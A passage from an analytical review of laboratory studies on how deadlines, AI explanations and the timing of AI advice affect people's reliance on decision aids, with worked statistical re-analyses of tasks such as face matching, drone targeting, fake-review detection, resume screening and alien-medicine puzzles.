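When the system was wrong, accuracy fell relative to first answers by 44.4% at 2 seconds, 45.3% at 5 seconds and 31.1% at 10 seconds. Hua and colleagues consider this broadly consistent with their prediction and call for a longer experiment with more system errors. If the pattern is real, the drop in accuracy doesn't grow steadily as the time limit gets shorter, since the figures for 2 and 5 seconds are almost the same.

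### Decisions to attack

In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) studied decisions that, unlike face matching, often have no right answer. They asked 36 cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels to act as drone operators and decide whether to attack a group of enemies. An attack was clearly justified in some scenarios and clearly wrong in others. In the "moral" scenarios, an attack would bring a military advantage but put civilians or infrastructure at high risk, while holding back could endanger allied troops. Participants had either 15 or 4 seconds to decide, with or without an AI's recommendation, which appeared after they had reviewed the details. The researchers expected the 4-second limit to make participants rely more on the AI and so change their decisions.

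The reported results on attacks don't support this. Participants attacked in 95.8% of the clearly justified cases, 1.8% of the clearly wrong ones and 60.3% of the moral ones. Scenario type was the only factor reported to significantly affect how often they attacked.

Participants did feel less responsible when they had the AI or less time. On a scale from −100 to 100, their average rating was 69.1 with the AI and 75.2 without it, and 70.8 at 4 seconds and 73.3 at 15 seconds. Salatino and colleagues connect the effect of time pressure with possible overreliance, but a person can feel less responsible for a decision and still make it independently. The share of attacks is not a good measure of reliance either. People who follow the AI more closely will attack more when it recommends attacking and less when it recommends holding back, so the average may not change. The paper doesn't report how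 often participants agreed with the AI.

*Split-Second Decisions*, a preprint about the same kind of drone task, comes closer to measuring overreliance because some of the AI's suggestions were obviously wrong. Having the AI made participants more likely to follow wrong and morally questionable recommendations, but time pressure did not increase this effect. The preprint suggests that moral decisions are more robust under pressure than researchers had thought. Alternatively, people may notice obvious errors quickly, in which case a short deadline might still do harm when the errors are subtle.

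The moral scenarios are poorly suited to studying overreliance. According to the supplement to *Split-Second Decisions*, the researchers chose 15 scenarios in which at least one of five expert officers would attack, and across these scenarios the officers chose to attack only 20% of the time. When experts disagree about the right decision, there is no agreed answer for judging whether the AI's recommendation is wrong.

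### When hurried people should follow an aid

When a question has two possible answers and one is right, it makes sense to follow an aid more often if its overall accuracy is higher than the person's unaided accuracy, because the aid will then be right in most of their disagreements. Someone who always follows the aid gains or loses exactly the difference between the two accuracies.

Suppose a person is right 88% of the time when unhurried and 75% of the time under a deadline. Always following the aid would change accuracy by:

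| Aid's accuracy | Unhurried person (88%) | Hurried person (75%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | −28 points | −15 points |
| 85% | −3 points | +10 points |
| 95% | +7 points | +20 points |

The deadline changes whether people should follow the 85% aid, but not the 60% or 95% aid, because the aid's accuracy should be compared with what the person can achieve in the time available. This would explain why relying on the aid under time pressure helped in Rice and colleagues' experiment only when the aid was reliable, and why the benefit was smaller when targets were easy.

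Someone who accepted every answer from the face-matching system would be right 92.3% of the time, well above the participants' average. Doing better requires knowing when to disagree with the system, and participants' confidence in their own answers was a poor guide. When participants called their first answer "definite", it was right only 73.9% of the time, while the system was right on 93.5% of the same pairs.

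An aid's overall accuracy can also hide large differences in how often each of its messages is right. In the luggage-screening experiment by Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey, the aid raised eight false alarms and missed one weapon in each block of 60 images. Half the images contained a weapon, so its "threat" message was right 29 times out of 37 (78%) and its "no threat" message 22 times out of 23 (96%). If a screener is right 88% of the time both on images marked "threat" and on images marked "no threat", she should usually believe "no threat" and trust her own judgement over "threat", at least if both kinds of mistake do equal harm. If missing a weapon is far worse than searching a bag unnecessarily, she may need to check the images in both groups herself.

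People need some idea of how accurate the aid is to follow any such rule. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) describe two earlier experiments on this in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*. In one, people adjusted their reliance to the system's real accuracy without being told what it was. In the other, people relied more on a system when the researchers stated a higher accuracy rate for it, although its real accuracy had not changed. An exaggerated accuracy claim could therefore cause overreliance even among people who are trying to rely on the aid sensibly.

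People also follow advice that contains no information. In two experiments described in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, a robot gave people random feedback after they had identified targets as enemies or civilian allies, and their accuracy fell by about 20%. The experiments didn't vary the deadline, but the rule implies that such advice could be worth following only if the deadline were so short that people could only guess.

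In research with a chatbot, the effect of the AI's help similarly depended on its accuracy. Shaw and Nave, in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people reasoning questions that invite a quick but wrong answer and let them consult an AI assistant, which the researchers had secretly made accurate or faulty. An accurate assistant reduced how much time pressure hurt performance, while a faulty one lowered accuracy whether or not people were under time pressure. Because a chatbot can give reasons along with its answer, the study does not cleanly isolate the effect of a recommendation alone.

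Hua and colleagues' participants would have been 13.4 points more accurate if an explanation had merely persuaded them to accept every recommendation. Testing whether an explanation also helps people catch errors takes many trials when the system is 92.3% accurate. Showing each participant 20 errors would require 260 pairs of faces at each time limit, ten times as many as Hua and colleagues used.

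## Laboratory experiments that vary both the deadline and the explanation

Few experiments have varied both the deadline and the explanation, and they tested very different explanations, from a chart of an aid's calculations to a chatbot's paragraph. In one experiment, the explanation seems to have stopped helping under time pressure, but none clearly shows that a short deadline made an explanation harmful.

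### Choosing a vehicle in 25 or 12 seconds

*Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure* (Tatasciore and Loft, 2024) reports the most direct test. Participants assigned uninhabited vehicles to missions. For each mission, an automated aid recommended a vehicle, and the participant accepted or rejected the recommendation. They had 25 seconds to decide in one condition and 12 in the other.

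*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), from the same research programme, describes a version of the task. Participants choose between two vehicles, each with a score for travel time, fuel use and how easily an enemy could discover it. Lower scores are better, and the importance of each score varies by mission. Rain or other conditions along a vehicle's route can raise or lower its scores. With low transparency, the display shows how the aid weighed the three scores. With high transparency, it also shows which conditions the aid took into account and how they affected each vehicle.

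Suppose travel time counts for 80% of the decision. The blue vehicle would take 30 minutes and the purple one 34, but rain on the blue vehicle's route adds 8 minutes, so purple is the better choice. The aid doesn't account for the rain and recommends blue. With low transparency, the operator has to find the rain on the map and redo the calculation. With high transparency, a bar shows 30 minutes for the blue vehicle with no rain symbol above it, so she only has to notice that the symbol is missing.

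Tatasciore and Loft found that people used the aid less accurately and considered the work more demanding when they had 12 seconds instead of 25. Higher transparency led them to use the aid more accurately, trust it more and find it more usable, but it did not reduce the harm from time pressure.

It would be easy to read this as showing that explanations stop helping when time is short. Invented accuracies show the difference:

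| | 25 seconds | 12 seconds | Loss from hurry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low transparency | 74% | 66% | 8 points |
| High transparency, if it helps equally at both deadlines | 80% | 72% | 8 points |
| High transparency, if it offsets most of the pressure | 80% | 78% | 2 points |
| High transparency, if it stops helping in a hurry | 80% | 66% | 14 points |

Tatasciore and Loft's result looks most like the second row. Hurried people did worse than unhurried people whichever display they had, but the better display still helped, so an employer who can't extend the deadline would want to use it. The benefit may not have been the same at both deadlines, since a benefit averaged over the two could come mainly from the longer one.

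The researchers conclude that time pressure can affect how people process highly transparent information. That is possible, but time pressure could equally have hurt parts of the task common to both displays, such as reading the map. If people had processed the extra information much worse under the 12-second deadline, its benefit should have shrunk.

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports that most of the benefit of transparency came from people accepting more of the aid's good advice, while their rejection of bad advice improved less. When an aid is usually right, this can raise accuracy considerably. Suppose the aid is right 75% of the time, and people accept 80% of its good advice and reject 60% of its bad advice. Their decisions are then right 75% of the time. If transparency raises acceptance of good advice to 88% and changes nothing else, accuracy rises to 81%,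 although people still accept 40% of the bad advice. Salatino and colleagues report that Tatasciore and Loft's participants detected fewer of the aid's errors with a 12-second deadline than with a 25-second one.

The design of the display may help explain this pattern. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which a green border marks the vehicle that the aid rates better on each score. When the aid makes a mistake, the border can mark the wrong vehicle. A hurried operator can see the border at a glance but has to compare the chart with the map to spot a missing rain symbol, and so may read only part of the explanation.

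Even so, the extra information seems to save time. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, 131 students had up to 25 seconds per mission, and they were both faster and more accurate with high transparency. Tatasciore and colleagues, who also tested letting users choose how much information to see, found that high transparency made decisions faster but not more accurate. When they combined their results with the group's earlier work on the task, high transparency improved both speed and accuracy. The chart spares operators some arithmetic, which may be why it remains useful under pressure.

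*Deciphering Automation Transparency*, by Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, separated the extra information from the recommendation in the same kind of task. The information improved decisions only when a recommendation came with it, even though people seemed to examine it more closely without one. The researchers had expected it to help most when people had no recommendation.

### Spotting fake reviews for a timed bonus

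Haduong and Smith tested explanations that took longer to read and were harder to check. Their 302 participants judged whether 24 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with an AI's answer. Of these, 99 saw only the answer, 102 saw the answer and highlighted words that had influenced it, and 101 saw the answer and a short paragraph written by ChatGPT.

Participants judged eight reviews under each of three payment schemes. In the ordinary scheme, a correct answer earned 50 cents. In the second, a wrong answer also cost 80 cents. In the third, only correct answers given within 30 seconds earned the 50 cents.

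Haduong and Smith report that under the ordinary scheme, the paragraph improved both kinds of appropriate reliance. People corrected more of their own mistakes when the AI was right and kept more of their right answers when it was wrong. The timed bonus cancelled this benefit. Both measures also fell in the group with highlighted words, but only the paragraph group's declines were statistically significant (p = 0.028 for corrections and 0.009 for kept answers, after adjusting for multiple tests). Under the timed scheme, paragraph readers accepted good corrections about as rarely as people with highlighted words. Even under the ordinary scheme, people with highlighted words had accepted good corrections less often than people without explanations.

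Stressed participants accepted fewer of the AI's good corrections and gave up more right answers, which suggests that they became worse at telling good advice from bad. Haduong and Smith suggest instead that these participants relied more on the AI. One participant did report going with its answer on timed reviews, and looking for typos and missing punctuation on the others. But if most people had done this, they would have accepted more of the AI's good corrections as well as more of its errors.

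#### Was time the problem?

Participants finished well within the 30-second limit on average, but some had much more to read than others. At 240 words a minute, a typical reading speed, the reviews would take between 11 and 30 seconds to read and a 50-word paragraph another 12, so someone with the longest review and a paragraph would need 42 seconds. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* also found that text lengthened decisions more than highlighting did. The limit may therefore have put paragraph readers under the most pressure, which would help explain why only they did significantly worse.

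Under the threat of losing money, people took 40% longer over their first answers and 10% longer to consider the AI's advice. Overall accuracy hardly changed, but paragraph readers again gave up significantly more right answers than under the ordinary scheme. A shortage of time can't explain this. Haduong and Smith suspect that the threat made people more sceptical of the advice, but greater scepticism should have made them keep more of their right answers. Whatever the cause, pressure can reduce the benefit of an explanation even when people slow down.

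#### A poor adviser with invented reasons

The AI classifier in this experiment was right 86% of the time on test data, but the researchers chose reviews so that half the answers participants saw were wrong, in order to observe how people handled both good and bad advice. They did not tell participants how accurate the classifier was. Someone who followed every recommendation would have scored 50%, slightly worse than participants' own first answers (about 52%). With an AI that was right 86% of the time, rushing and accepting its answers would have raised accuracy greatly. The experiment can therefore show whether time pressure makes people worse at telling good advice from bad, but not whether people under time pressure would do worse with a useful AI.

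The explanatory paragraphs had little connection to how the classifier reached its answers. Haduong and Smith gave ChatGPT each review with the classifier's label and asked it to explain the label in fewer than 50 words. ChatGPT could have defended the opposite label just as easily. In one paragraph, it called a review deceptive because the review praised the hotel too much and mentioned no downsides. All 24 reviews were positive, so the same criticism could have applied to many of the genuine ones. With extra time, a reader could think about that reason but still not find out why the classifier produced its label.

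The highlighted words reflected how the classifier made its predictions, but they often made little sense to people. In one example, the classifier treated the word "is" as a sign that a review was genuine. Participants looked for different signs, with 24 saying they checked grammar, typos and punctuation, and 23 saying they looked at how specific the review was.

#### What the statistics support

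Each measure of reliance rested on very few decisions. Under each payment scheme, a participant saw four right recommendations and four wrong ones. Since first answers were right about half the time, each participant had only about two chances per scheme to accept a good correction and about two to keep a right answer against bad advice. Changing one answer could move a participant's score on either measure by 50 percentage points. With 100 people in a group, much of this noise averages out, but small differences between groups remain uncertain.

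In Haduong and Smith's regressions, pressure is associated with people keeping about 16% fewer of their right answers, and explanations with about 21% fewer. The regressions show no clear effect of either on how often people accept good corrections. But each regression combines the timed bonus and the threat of losing money into one pressure term, and highlighting and paragraphs into one explanation term. None has a term for the interaction between pressure and explanation, so they can't show whether pressure changed the effect of explanations.

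The claim that the fall was larger in one group than in the other rests on separate tests within each group. Even if only one group's fall is significant, the difference between the two falls may not be. Suppose one group's score falls by 12 points and another's by 6, each with a standard error of 4. Only the first fall is significant, but the difference between them is 6 points with a standard error of about 5.7, which could easily be chance.

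The accuracy results conflict. According to the text, the paragraph group was significantly more accurate than the other two, but the table lists the same figures for all three groups, with final accuracy of 55% under the ordinary scheme and 52% with the timed bonus. The regression links explanations to lower accuracy, but it uses a single term for the three groups, so the direction of the effect depends on how the researchers numbered them. These results don't establish whether the paragraph made people more accurate, with or without a deadline.

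All these results come from the August 2025 revision. The first version, from 2024, reached a more favourable conclusion about pressure. In the revision, Haduong and Smith reject their hypothesis that the threat of losing money would make reliance more appropriate, and they report that time pressure had a largely consistent negative effect.

### Screening resumes with and without a limit

If people fail to use explanations because they are short of time, removing the time limit should help. Cecil, Lermer and colleagues (2024) tested this in a series of online experiments with a simulated hiring task, reported in *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice*. Participants judged whether 16 applicants were suitable to be head of quality management at a car company. Each applicant had a two-page resume, and half met the listed criteria. The AI's advice was correct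 for 75% of the applicants.

One group had no advice, a second saw the AI's recommendation, and a third saw the recommendation with a heatmap that coloured the words that most influenced it. The researchers hoped the colours would help people find the key phrases quickly and notice mistakes. Participants in earlier experiments in the series had complained that 45 seconds per resume was too short, so Experiment 2a allowed 60 seconds. Many still felt rushed, so Experiment 2b removed the limit.

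| | 60 seconds (Experiment 2a) | No limit (Experiment 2b) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 328 | 143 |
| No advice | 70.6% | 72.7% |
| Recommendation alone | 73.7% | 72.8% |
| Recommendation and heatmap | 74.4% | 73.6% |

The heatmap added 0.7 percentage points with the time limit and 0.8 without it, and neither difference was significant. In Experiment 2a, the group with heatmaps and the group with only recommendations were almost equally accurate. This is the relevant comparison for judging heatmaps, although only the heatmap group did significantly better than the group with no advice. On average, neither group with advice beat the 75% that they could have scored by accepting every recommendation.

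The time limit doesn't seem to explain why people accepted wrong advice either. Cecil and colleagues assigned the AI's errors to resumes at random, so accuracy on those resumes can be compared with that of people who had no advice. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 9.5 points with a 60-second limit (from 70.6% to 61.1%) and by 10.6 points without one (from 72.7% to 62.1%). These figures combine people with and without heatmaps.

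The regressions allow a closer look at what the heatmap did. Converting their odds into percentages gives these approximate accuracies for a typical participant and resume:

| | Recommendation alone | With heatmap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI right, 60 seconds | 81% | 80% |
| AI right, no limit | 77% | 80% |
| AI wrong, 60 seconds | 59% | 65% |
| AI wrong, no limit | 67% | 60% |

With a 60-second limit, people who saw heatmaps resisted wrong advice slightly better than people who didn't, but with no limit they resisted it slightly worse. This is the opposite of the pattern expected if time pressure made explanations harmful. Neither effect was significant on its own. Based on the published standard errors, the difference between them has a p-value of about 0.06, so it could be chance, particularly as nobody predicted it.

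Comparing two experiments is also weaker than comparing time limits within one, because Cecil and colleagues did not randomly assign people to the limits and the samples may have differed in other ways. The samples were also small for this purpose, with only 309 people receiving advice across the two experiments. Assuming equal groups and independent decisions, the time limit could have changed the heatmap's effect on overall accuracy by about 5 points in either direction without the researchers being able to detect it. The results show that lack of time was not the only reason heatmaps failed, but time may still matter.

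Both experiments have other weaknesses. The participants were students, and their mistakes had no real consequences. They also gave only one answer per resume, so overreliance on the AI is hard to distinguish from the participants' own mistakes.

#### A simpler explanation

Some participants found the heatmaps overwhelming, so Cecil and colleagues tried bar charts with another 320 people in Experiment 2c. Each bar showed how far the applicant met one criterion, and was green if the criterion was fully met and red if not. An applicant was suitable only if every bar was green. If the AI rejected someone whose bars were all green, participants could see the contradiction without reading the resume.

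Accuracy was 72.0% without advice, 72.6% with the recommendation alone and 74.3% with the charts. The gain from the charts was again not significant, and people were no better at rejecting wrong advice. But they became more confident in their decisions when the advice was wrong. The researchers suggest that the charts made the AI's errors easier to spot, so people felt surer about overruling it. However, accuracy on those cases did not clearly rise, so the charts may also have reassured people who were making a mistake.

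The paper doesn't state whether this experiment had a time limit, so we can't tell from it how a deadline affects the usefulness of charts. But the experiment does show that simplifying an explanation isn't always enough to make it useful.

### Searching for Waldo

*Investigating the Temporal Aspects of AI Explanations* (Greinecker, 2025), a master's thesis, varied both the time limit and the explanation in an online experiment. The 239 participants searched crowded pictures for the cartoon character Waldo, with an AI suggesting whether he was there. Each person had a time limit for half of the decisions. There were four groups of 59 or 60 people. One saw only the AI's suggestion, one also saw its confidence, one also saw highlighting that imitated a common explanation method, and one saw the suggestion with both the confidence and the highlighting.

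With the time limit, people were less accurate and less confident, and they followed the AI more. Highlighting made them faster and more likely to follow the AI, but not more accurate. It increased agreement mainly when the AI correctly predicted that Waldo was there and when it wrongly predicted that he wasn't.

The effort of checking the AI's answer could explain both. If the AI says Waldo is in the picture and highlights the right spot, the person can confirm it at a glance. If it says he is absent, no highlight can prove that, so the person has to search the whole picture. Someone who sees highlights may assume that the AI has searched thoroughly and stop looking too early. Greinecker warns that highlights could mislead a doctor in the same way into accepting that a patient has no tumour.

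The abstract reports separate effects of the deadline and the highlighting, but it doesn't report that either changed the other's effect. The thesis therefore gives reason to worry about both, without showing that highlighting misleads people more when they are rushed.

Another master's thesis, *From Recommendations to Decisions*, concludes that time pressure limits the usefulness of explainable AI, but its experiment didn't vary the deadline. All 94 participants had eight minutes to play an educational puzzle game. Of those who played without recommendations, 42.4% finished, compared with 13.1% of those who had them. The recommendations might have been just as distracting with unlimited time. The large gap is also between people with and without recommendations, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the explanations.

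### Do explanations become harmful when time is short?

A deadline makes an explanation harmful only if people who see the explanation do worse under that deadline than people who see the recommendation alone, and this disadvantage shrinks or disappears when they have more time.

| Study and explanation | With more time | With less time | Did the deadline change the explanation's effect? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
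| Tatasciore and Loft: aid's calculations | 25 seconds; helped on average across both deadlines | 12 seconds | Transparency did not offset the pressure |
| Haduong and Smith: paragraph | Ordinary bonus; improved reliance | Bonus only within 30 seconds; benefit gone | Probably, but no direct test |
| Haduong and Smith: highlighted words | Ordinary bonus; fewer good corrections accepted | Bonus only within 30 seconds; reliance worse | Unclear |
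| Cecil and colleagues: heatmap | No limit; +0.8 points, not significant | 60 seconds; +0.7 points, not significant | No sign of it in overall accuracy, but the comparison is between experiments |
| Greinecker: highlighting | No limit; no gain in accuracy on average across both conditions | Time limit | No change reported |

The paragraph explanation in Haduong and Smith's experiment comes closest to supporting the claim. Under the timed bonus, people who read it seem to have accepted fewer good corrections than people without explanations, whose acceptance hardly changed under pressure. But Haduong and Smith did not test this difference directly, and their accuracy figures conflict, so it is unclear whether the readers' final answers were worse. There is better evidence that the paragraph lost its benefit under the timed bonus. Its reasons were invented and the AI was wrong half the time,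 so this may not apply to explanations that help people check a mostly reliable AI.

The other experiments give the claim little support. Tatasciore and Loft's display helped despite the time pressure. Cecil and colleagues' heatmaps had little effect at either time limit, and the hint of harm came from the experiment with no time limit. In Greinecker's experiment, highlighting made people more likely to accept one kind of error, but there is no evidence that the deadline caused this.

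A deadline could still make some explanations harmful without these experiments detecting it. Suppose researchers repeated the resume task with four groups, with or without heatmaps and with or without a time limit. They would need about 620 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point change in the heatmaps' effect on overall accuracy. Overreliance is harder to measure because each person would see only four wrong recommendations. For the same chance of detecting a change in the heatmaps' effect on overreliance, they would need about 740 people if the change were 10 points and nearly 3,000 if it were 5. Showing each person more wrong recommendations would reduce these numbers.

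The range of deadlines is also narrow. The shortest stated limit was 12 seconds, and no study compared more than two time conditions, so the studies could have missed a benefit at a deadline between the two. An explanation that is harmless at 12 seconds might mislead at 4, when people have time to see a highlight but not to compare it with anything.

The type of explanation may matter more than the deadline. Tatasciore and Loft's display did part of the participant's work, and similar displays have made decisions faster. The written paragraph in the other experiment gave people more to read and no way to check how the AI had reached its answer. The display would plausibly hold up better under time pressure, but the two experiments also differed in their tasks, participants and AI systems, so the comparison is only suggestive. Cecil and colleagues' bar charts complicate it further, because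 they could reveal some of the AI's mistakes at a glance, yet people given the charts were no better at rejecting wrong advice. They may not have looked closely at the bars, or they may have seen the contradictions and trusted the AI anyway, and accuracy figures alone can't show which.

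## Laboratory experiments on showing the recommendation before or after a first judgement

Designers can also choose when people see the AI's recommendation. Showing it with the question can save time, because checking a proposed answer is often quicker than finding one. Asking for a first judgement makes people think for themselves before the AI can influence them, but it makes them answer twice. A deadline strengthens the case for each approach. Saving time matters more when people are hurried, and if hurry makes them anchor more on the recommendation, forming their own judgement first matters more too.

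### A puzzle with a good answer and a better one

Swaroop and colleagues compared the two orders with and without time pressure in their alien-medicine task. Each alien had a list of symptoms and its own treatment plan, a set of logical rules. One alien had thirst, vomiting, bloating, a migraine and brain fog. Under its plan, brain fog led to low blood pressure, and low blood pressure with a migraine, thirst and bloating called for tranquilizers. Tranquilizers so accounted for four of the five symptoms, while vitamins would also have worked but accounted for only three. Participants earned 1 point for the medicine that accounted for the most symptoms, half a point for another that worked, and nothing for the rest.

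The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an effective but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time, so it would have scored 0.70 on its own. The researchers had it recommend the best medicine the first two times, because earlier work had shown that people who see an AI fail at the start tend to distrust it afterwards.

The explanation named an intermediate symptom, in this example low blood pressure. With that hint, a participant could go straight to the relevant rules and confirm that tranquilizers worked. To find out whether they were the best choice, she still had to try the other medicines. About half the puzzles were hard, meaning that finding the best medicine took more steps.

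One group had no AI, one saw the advice before making a first judgement, and one saw it afterwards. A fourth group got one of these three arrangements at random for each puzzle. Under time pressure, participants saw the 60-second countdown for each alien and the clock for the whole session. Otherwise they saw neither clock, although their sessions were just as long.

### Hurry that outlasts the clock

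In Experiment 1, 159 people worked four shifts of five minutes each, with the clocks visible in every other shift.

| Experiment 1 | Score, no clocks | Score, clocks | Seconds, no clocks | Seconds, clocks | Overreliance, no clocks | Overreliance, clocks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 0.58 | 0.59 | 63 | 41 | – | – |
| Advice-first | 0.74 | 0.72 | 48 | 39 | 51% | 56% |
| Advice-second | 0.75 | 0.75 | 65 | 56 | 37% | 42% |
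| Mixed | 0.70 | 0.65 | 61 | 44 | 59% | 65% |

The researchers had predicted that the clocks would increase overreliance in the advice-first group, but the rise from 51% to 56% was not significant (p = 0.13). The order of the shifts may explain this. Participants who started without clocks were slow in their first shift. When they worked without clocks again after a shift with them, they stayed fast, apparently because they had learned to hurry.

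They might have improved with practice, since the later shift came after ten minutes of solving puzzles. But practice can't easily explain the contrast with Experiment 2, in which some people worked for the same 20 minutes without ever seeing a clock. When the advice came first, these people averaged 76 seconds per alien, compared with 48 in the unclocked shifts of Experiment 1. With clocks, the averages in the two experiments were almost identical (41 and 39 seconds). Some of the difference may come from the five-minute shifts, which could feel hurried even without a clock.

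If the habit is real, careful checking may not return as soon as a busy period ends. In the 2010 target-identification experiment, people similarly kept following an aid after the time pressure had gone. The habit could also have made the deadline's effect look too small in the studies by Haduong and Smith and by Greinecker, because both had the same people work with and without time pressure. Anyone who worked under time pressure first may have carried some of that hurry into the other condition.

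### Separate groups for hurried and unhurried people

In Experiment 2, Swaroop and colleagues therefore assigned each of 316 new participants to a single 20-minute session, either with or without clocks.

| Experiment 2 | Score, no clocks | Score, clocks | Seconds, no clocks | Seconds, clocks | Overreliance, no clocks | Overreliance, clocks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 0.66 | 0.51 | 86 | 44 | – | – |
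| Advice-first | 0.77 | 0.74 | 76 | 41 | 41% | 59% |
| Advice-second | 0.79 | 0.76 | 79 | 55 | 36% | 44% |
| Mixed | 0.73 | 0.73 | 76 | 54 | 50% | 44% |

Without clocks, the three groups with AI help did not differ significantly in score, speed or overreliance. With clocks, the advice-first group was significantly faster than the advice-second group (p = 0.02) and overrelied more (p = 0.04). Their scores were similar. The clocks raised overreliance in the advice-first group from 41% to 59% (p = 0.008).

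Time pressure lowered scores by 0.15 points per alien among people without AI, but by only 0.03 among people with advice, whether they saw it before or after making a first judgement. Under time pressure, both advice groups scored higher on average than the AI would have alone, although the researchers found that this complementarity came from the participants who overrelied less on the AI.

The score fell by only 0.03 even though overreliance rose by 18 percentage points. The AI's recommendation was flawed for 40% of the aliens, so the rise amounts to about seven more matches with flawed advice per 100 aliens. If each had replaced the best medicine with a wrong one, the group would have lost seven points per 100 aliens instead of three. But half of the flawed recommendations were for medicines that worked. If the AI had recommended vitamins in the example above, a hurried participant could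 have confirmed that they worked, accepted half a point and moved on. That counts as overreliance, but it could be a sensible way to use her time when other aliens were waiting.

Some of the 18-point increase may not be reliance on the AI. As in Ana's case, hurried people can match more of the AI's errors just by making more mistakes of their own, and the people without AI did choose worse medicines when they hurried. The researchers don't report how often that group's answers matched the flawed recommendations the AI would have given, so we don't know how much of the increase came from the advice.

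### Points per minute

Dividing the average score by the average time gives a rough measure of output. Without clocks, the two orders were equally productive, at about 0.61 points a minute for advice-first and 0.60 for advice-second. With clocks, they were not:

| With clocks, per minute | No AI | Advice-first | Advice-second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aliens treated | 1.36 | 1.46 | 1.09 |
| Points earned | 0.70 | 1.08 | 0.83 |
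| Points missed | 0.67 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

Over a 20-minute session, people who saw the advice first would earn about 5.1 more points than people who saw it second, but they would also miss 2.4 more. Showing the advice second is better only if missing a point does at least 2.1 times as much harm as earning one does good (5.1 ÷ 2.4). That ratio would probably be lower than 2.1 for sorting photos and higher for treating patients.

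The threshold is very uncertain because it depends on a 0.02 difference in average scores, which is smaller than its standard error. If the true difference were 0.06, the threshold would fall to 1.3. If there were no true difference, advice-first would be better whenever treating an alien did more good than harm.

The calculation also assumes that there is always another patient. If a doctor has ten patients to see and nothing else to do, she gains nothing by finishing early and should use whichever order gives the better decisions. In this experiment, advice-second took 14 seconds longer per alien for an extra 0.02 points, or nearly 12 minutes for each additional point. That might be worthwhile for a doctor with free time, but probably not for one with a full waiting room.

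Judging by points per minute alone would also favour accepting recommendations without thinking. Someone who could accept every recommendation in 10 seconds would earn 4.2 points a minute, almost four times as many as the hurried advice-first group, and miss 1.8. This would be better than either order unless missing a point did more than about 2.2 times as much harm as earning one did good, in which case advice-second would be best. On these figures, the advice-first group's way of working is never the best of the three, because it is too slow when mistakes do little harm and too error-prone when they do a lot. The 10 seconds is an invented figure and the scores are uncertain, so this isn't a general case against advice-first, but a designer who wants people to check the AI's answers should be able to say what the checking is for.

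### Did the clocks change which order was better?

Swaroop and colleagues conclude that time pressure changes how the two orders compare, because the differences in speed and overreliance were significant only in the conditions with clocks. But as with Haduong and Smith's results, finding a significant difference in one condition and not in another doesn't establish that the effect of order differs between them.

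The published averages and standard errors allow a rough test of whether the clocks affected advice-first and advice-second differently. Advice-first was 3 seconds faster than advice-second without clocks and 14 seconds faster with them, so the clocks widened the gap by 11 seconds, with a standard error of about 9. They widened the gap in overreliance by 10 percentage points, also with a standard error of about 9. Either result could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.2). The evidence for a difference is stronger in proportional terms, because the clocks cut decision times by 46% for advice-first and 30% for advice-second (p ≈ 0.04). However, the published standard errors are rounded, and a small change in them could push that p-value past 0.05.

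Other results from the same research count against the idea. In Experiment 1, advice-first was 17 seconds faster and the gap in overreliance was 14 points, both with and without clocks, although the habit of hurrying could have hidden a change. In the mixed condition of Experiment 2, which avoids that problem, participants without clocks took 60 seconds when the advice came first and 95 when it came second, and participants with clocks took 43 and 66. Advice-first took about 35% less time in both cases. The experiments give stronger evidence that advice-first saves time than that it saves a larger share of the time when people hurry.

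The countdown's suggested time was also longer in the advice-second condition, with 60 seconds for the first answer and another 20 for the revision, compared with 60 seconds per alien in the advice-first condition. People given a longer suggested time may take longer, whatever the order. A workplace with a fixed limit might not allow the extra 20 seconds. With a 45-second limit, the average person in the hurried advice-first group would finish in time, but the average person in the advice-second group would not.

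Every recommendation in these experiments came with an explanation. The advice-first group may have been fast because it had an answer to check or because the intermediate symptom showed it where to look, and the data can't separate these two possibilities. The researchers ask whether a recommendation alone would give similar results. Their explanations were also unusually easy to verify, because all the rules were on the screen. Testing whether order changes how a deadline affects the value of an explanation would require eight groups, covering both orders, with and without explanations, at two deadlines. To detect an effect of the same size, the experiment would need about 16 times as many people as a comparison of two groups.

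### Searching luggage in 4.5 or 9 seconds

*Human performance consequences of automated decision aids* describes two experiments by Tobias Rieger and Dietrich Manzey in which the timing of an aid's advice seems to have affected accuracy. Participants inspected X-rays of luggage for either 4.5 or 9 seconds. Some worked alone, some with a highly reliable aid and some with a less reliable one. In the first experiment, people with an aid saw its advice before inspecting the X-ray. In the second, they saw it afterwards, before making their final decision.

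When the aid gave its advice before people made their own judgement, the shorter time limit hurt performance with or without the aid. When the advice came after a first judgement, the shorter limit hurt only the people working without an aid. The researchers conclude that an aid can reduce the harm from time pressure, but only if its advice follows the person's own assessment. In both experiments, people with an aid mostly did worse than the aid alone would have done.

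This seems to conflict with the alien experiments, where hurry cost both orders the same 0.03 points. But the two sets of experiments differ in several ways that could matter:

| | Alien medicine | Luggage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Work | Applying rules on the screen | Searching an image |
| Time pressure | Countdown that people could overrun, covering the whole decision | 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect the image |
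| Advice | Recommendation with explanation | Recommendation |
| Orders compared | Within one experiment | Between two experiments |
| Aided people compared with the AI alone | Better on average | Mostly worse |

Whether the time limit covers the advice may matter most. In the luggage experiments, the limit applied only to inspecting the X-ray, so advice that came afterwards could correct a poor inspection. Hua and colleagues also limited only the viewing time in their face-matching task, and the advice shown afterwards made up for part of the harm from hurry. In the alien task, the time limits covered the advice too.

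Simple arithmetic shows how this could happen. Suppose people keep their answer whenever the aid agrees, and give way in a fixed share *s* of disagreements, whether the aid is right or wrong. Their final accuracy is then an average of the two:

final accuracy = *s* × aid's accuracy + (1 − *s*) × accuracy of first answers

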